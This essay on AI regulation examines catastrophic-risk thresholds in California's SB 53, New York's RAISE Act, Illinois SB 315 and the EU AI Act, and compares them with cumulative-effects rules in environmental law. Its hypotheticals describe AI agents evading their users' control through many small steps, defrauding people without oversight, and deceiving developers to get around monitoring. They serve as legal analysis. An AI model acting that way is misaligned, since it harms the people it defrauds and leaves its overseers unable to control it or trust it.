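Central control can reduce the risk of a decisive act while creating a different danger. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.2% chance a year of accidentally causing a catastrophe. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one is about 33%. If a government puts all the work under one agency with the same 0.2% yearly chance, the 20-year chance falls to about 4%. But the total risk is higher than before if the agency's leaders also have more than about a 1.8% chance each year of using the technology to seize lasting power.

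Better alignment doesn't remove this trade-off. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) argues that an AI that fully follows human goals will pursue thoughtless or malicious ones if its controllers have them. Alignment makes a takeover by the AI less likely but could give a few people unprecedented power that perhaps nobody can be trusted with.

Giving the central body power to block a dangerous project, but not to run one, can reduce the conflict. An inspector who can refuse a licence needs much less control than an agency that owns every advanced model. However, if power is split between two bodies that must agree, they may respond too slowly to an attack that takes four minutes.

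Safeguards against slow harm can conflict in similar ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that AI systems which flatter users less might help prevent gradual disempowerment by leaving fewer people in personalised bubbles of belief. But letting AI systems override some users' commitments gives developers influence over what those users think and do. People worried about disempowerment could reasonably object both to the flattery and to this way of reducing it.

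To limit delegation to AI, Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to fund human participation. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the limits, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. They also suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with competitors. A delegate could help a citizen understand a law that no human wrote, but understanding the law would then be one more task the citizen no longer did alone.

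An assessor should therefore run each proposed safeguard through the table a second time, as a possible source of harm. For an emergency power to shut down every AI system in a country, the assessor would consider under the decisive-act column what happens if somebody uses the power by mistake. If hospitals and benefit payments depend on those systems, the shutdown could itself be a catastrophe. Testing the shutdown in one region at a time would reveal that dependence early enough to reduce it.

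## Writing thresholds that count single incidents or running totals

Laws are safeguards too, and a few words in a definition can decide which harms they cover. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". In the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack, this means a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses above $1 billion. The law counts only harm "arising from a single incident". During that incident, the model must be doing at least one of three things:

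- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An AI agent's attack on a national grid easily fits this definition. If the agent instead blacks out the country because it misread an instruction, the damage is the same, but the event may not fit any of the three types. The purchasing agent at the logistics firm may evade its user's control for two years, but none of its fifty small steps costs anyone $1 billion. The benefits ministry has no incident, and nobody there does anything on the list.

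SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including one kind that need not involve any completed harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This rule is the part of the law closest to addressing the patient accumulation of small acts. But it covers only deception of the developer, so it would not apply to the purchasing agent, which would be deceiving the logistics firm.

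### How the wording changed

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, did combine the damage from some related incidents. The June 2024 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), covered $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". It also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The version that passed, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, referred to a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024).

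SB 53 began with similar wording. In July 2025 it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for that month's hearing. By September only "single incident" remained. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists narrower definitions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, but it doesn't explain why "scheme, or course of conduct" was cut. The threshold for deaths and injuries fell from more than 100 people to more than 50, which broadened the definition.

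The final law doesn't define "single incident". A court could treat a year of connected thefts as one incident, but a developer's lawyers would point out that legislators removed wording that clearly covered a scheme.

New York and Illinois then adopted almost the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations on New York's RAISE Act with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original article and repeats California's amounts and its "single incident" wording. The version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also repeats them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical"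 to the other two. Because New York and Illinois largely followed California, the states' agreement is weak evidence that three legislatures separately considered slow harm and decided to leave it out.

Article 3(65) of the European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss and doesn't require an incident.

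A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet the Act's duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. Assessments can therefore cover slow harm, but that depends largely on the developer's decision to include it.

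| Text | Harm and amount | Are related incidents added? | Does slow social harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, from listed causes | Yes for a series of cyberattacks; unstated for other crimes | Not under the listed causes |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Yes, within one scheme or course of conduct | No |
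| SB 53 as enacted, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Only if they count as a "single incident" | No |
| EU AI Act | Significant impact on the EU market, with no fixed amount | The definition needs no incident | Yes, if it is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | The assessment needs no incident | Yes, if the developer identifies it |

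Even in Europe, the reporting rules cover less than the assessment rules. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads to harm such as a death or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could therefore list people's growing dependence on AI as a systemic risk and never have an incident to report.

### What applies in December 2026

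The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and that the New York and Illinois laws will take effect in January 2027. Hochul signed the final New York text on March 27, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. Under all three laws, developers must also warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

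The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk began to apply in August 2025. Its timetable gave the European Commission the power to fine developers a year later.

Congress could still override the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but no federal statute displaces them, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. The pending FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has proposed letting more protective state laws stand, so a state might keep a rule covering cumulative harm if that rule were judged more protective.

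### Ten million losses of $200

Suppose a criminal group starts an AI agent and then stops supervising it. The agent sends false invoices for a year, and ten million people lose $200 each, a total of $2 billion.

The thefts meet every condition in SB 53 except perhaps the requirement that the losses come from a single incident. They total more than $1 billion, the money is property, and the law's list of covered conduct includes obtaining property by deception without human oversight. If the whole campaign is a single incident, it counts. If each theft is a separate incident, none of them does, because the largest took only $200.

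Whether many small thefts count as one incident could depend on how quickly they happen. If the agent took $200 from each of ten million bank accounts in one hour, most people would call it a single incident, even though the victims would lose the same amount if the agent did it more slowly.

The texts differ further on two variations. In one, 10,000 unrelated fraudsters each use the same model to steal from 1,000 people. In the other, the model gives ten million customers slightly bad financial advice, but nobody steals anything.

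| Text | One agent's fraud | 10,000 unrelated fraudsters | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Only if the year is one incident | Almost certainly not | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Yes, as one scheme | Probably not, because there are 10,000 schemes | No |
| SB 1047 as passed | Probably | Possibly, if the model acted with little supervision | No |
| EU AI Act | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

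SB 1047 does better on the first two because its clause on crimes committed by a model required $500 million of damage but didn't say the damage had to come from one incident. The EU entries are uncertain because nobody has fixed what "significant" means. If all the victims lived in the EU, $2 billion would be roughly 0.01% of its yearly output. The risk would also have to be specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can write false invoices.

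The thefts would still be illegal. The federal wire-fraud statute covers a "scheme or artifice to defraud", so prosecutors can charge the whole campaign however small each loss was. Under consumer-protection law, small losses to many people can also count as a substantial injury, as they did in the API Trade card-fraud case. New York's RAISE Act leaves duties under other laws in place. The state attorney general's new AI unit will also use existing data-security law, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

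These laws mostly apply to whoever took the money or mishandled the data. They don't require the model's developer to plan for ten million small thefts or to report them once they begin. In the bad-advice case there may be no offender, and a customer who lost $200 is unlikely to sue.

### Is a single-incident rule reasonable?

When harm comes from a single incident, a company can tell when its duty to report begins. In New York, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. The report must give the incident's date. Ten million thefts have no single date, and their total passes $1 billion only after about six months. The developer might not notice when it does, since the losses appear in bank records that it can't see.

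Cause is also easier to prove for a single incident. Investigators can trace a blackout to commands in a log. If a ministry's staff can no longer process claims without AI, AI may have contributed, but so may budget cuts and retirements. A developer could reasonably object to being penalized for not reporting a loss that it only partly caused and learned about years later.

Companies want definitions they can apply everywhere. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned that differing state definitions of AI products would create uncertainty (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The same concern would apply if three states each added up harm differently.

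However, most of these are reasons to have a clear rule, and a rule about totals can be clear. US banks already add up a customer's cash transactions over one business day. "More than $1 billion in any 365 days" is at least as clear as "more than $1 billion in a single incident", because the statutes don't say where one incident ends and the next begins. A developer that wants to avoid a report can currently count a year of connected thefts as ten million separate incidents. The ban on misleading statements might not prevent this, because statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

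The problem of proving cause is harder to answer, and it justifies a different reporting duty for slow harm. Large developers in California already send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Legislators could require a table of totals in such a report and keep the 15-day or 72-hour deadline for sudden events. Developers could estimate the totals and state their uncertainty, and nobody would have to prove that a model caused a particular loss.

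The legislators knew about slow harms, since the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes "systemic risks" such as disruption of the labour market and failures that spread because many sectors rely on the same few models. The definition includes none of these, and annual state reports won't cover them either. The reports will combine information about critical safety incidents, but each incident must first meet the definition by itself.

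### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies set their own severity levels, mostly well above those in the state laws. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so an assessor should use the definition in the version in force. The $2 billion fraud is about a hundredth of either company's dollar figure.

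Under OpenAI's framework, the damage can come from more than one incident. OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition excludes slow harm that people can still correct. The ministry's loss of skills might qualify as irremediable by year fifteen, but by then a warning would be too late. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and none of them includes dependence on AI.

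Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to covering cumulative harm. Its September 2025 version added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model". The threshold covers additional expected harm "at severe scale", which can come from many small effects. But the framework doesn't give a number for "severe" or a period over which to add up the harm.

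So none of the three frameworks sets a running total that would trigger action. Their thresholds mainly describe what a model could do, which a developer can test before release. A running total builds up only after release, so the frameworks would need a second kind of threshold to cover it.

### What environmental law does instead

For half a century, environmental regulators have had to deal with small acts that add up. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations issued in 1978 required agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. In the regulations' words, cumulative impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". The regulations also barred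 agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking a project into small parts.

Suppose fish in a river need at least 75% of its natural flow, and each mill on the river takes 3%. Eight mills take 24%, but a ninth brings the total to 27% and leaves too little water for the fish. An assessor who studied the ninth mill alone would see that it takes only 3% and approve it. In a cumulative-effects assessment, the assessor starts with the river, lists everything that draws on it, and compares the total with the 25% that can be taken without harming the fish.

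An Irish rule on peat extraction shows what can happen when a threshold ignores totals. It required an environmental assessment only above 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice noted that no peat project had ever been assessed, although small-scale extraction had intensified and was steadily destroying bogs. The court ruled that a country can't set thresholds by size alone if this lets projects escape assessment that would together have significant effects. A "single incident" threshold could likewise leave harms unexamined because each is too small, even if their total is large.

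The record of these assessments is mixed. The US law requires agencies to study harm but doesn't forbid them to approve it. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig argued that Canada's assessments were so poor that they might be doing more harm than good, partly because they concentrated on getting individual projects approved. Duinker and Greig wanted regional studies instead. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that adds up effects across developers. A company preparing to release one model doesn't have the data to do this and has little incentive to try.

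The American rules have also become much weaker. The federal government deleted the requirement to consider cumulative effects in 2020, restored it in 2022, and withdrew the whole set of regulations in 2025, although the statute remains. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency approving an 88-mile railway in Utah didn't have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those were separate projects. The court also told judges to defer more to agencies on how far a study should reach. EU law still requires developers to describe a project's cumulative effects with other existing or approved projects.

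This history supports both sides of the argument about AI thresholds. Officials have added up small harms from unrelated actors for decades, so it can be done. But a duty to consider everything foreseeable let opponents of a project keep suing over omissions, which made the duty unpopular. An AI rule would be less vulnerable to such lawsuits if it specified in advance what to add up.

### Four choices for a drafter

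#### Unit

The drafter first has to choose what to count. A threshold for the invoice fraud can count dollars. The ministry saves money every year while its staff lose their skills, so its threshold might instead count the share of claims that no caseworker decides. For the purchasing agent, the threshold could count the systems it can change. A law that covers all three needs a separate total for each, because lost skills can't be converted into dollars.

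If the law also keeps a threshold for single incidents, it should define an incident. One option is to use correction time, so that all harm done before a competent defender could find and change its cause counts as one incident. A theft from ten million accounts in one hour would then be one incident, while a year of false invoices would go into the running total.

#### Window

At an even pace, the invoice fraud takes about $164 million in any 30 days. It would never reach a limit of $1 billion per 30 days. It would reach the same limit over 365 days halfway through the year, when half the money has already gone. If a lower threshold of $100 million triggered an early report, the fraud would reach it on day 19.

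The window should also roll forward each day, because a fraud that took $1.8 billion evenly from July to June would stay under a limit of $1 billion per calendar year.

#### Actor

The rule also has to state whose acts to add together. If it counts only what one agent or one scheme does, it will catch the criminal group and miss the 10,000 unrelated fraudsters. A rule that counts everything done with one model will catch both. But if the fraudsters spread their thefts equally over five companies' models, each company will see $400 million, and only a regulator that collects all five totals will see the full $2 billion.

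The duty should therefore depend on who can see and change the total. A developer can report on its own model, and a ministry can report on its 10,000 offices. For harm spread across a whole economy, the law has to require a public body to calculate the total and give it the power to demand the figures.

#### Baseline

People sent false invoices long before AI. If similar fraud cost $300 million a year before the model's release and costs $2 billion now, the increase is $1.7 billion, still above the limit. That is an upper estimate of what the model added, since fraud might have grown without it.

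If the drafter instead compared each year with the one before, losses of $2 billion in the second year of the fraud would show no increase. The law should set the baseline at a date before the technology came into wide use and require someone to record it then.
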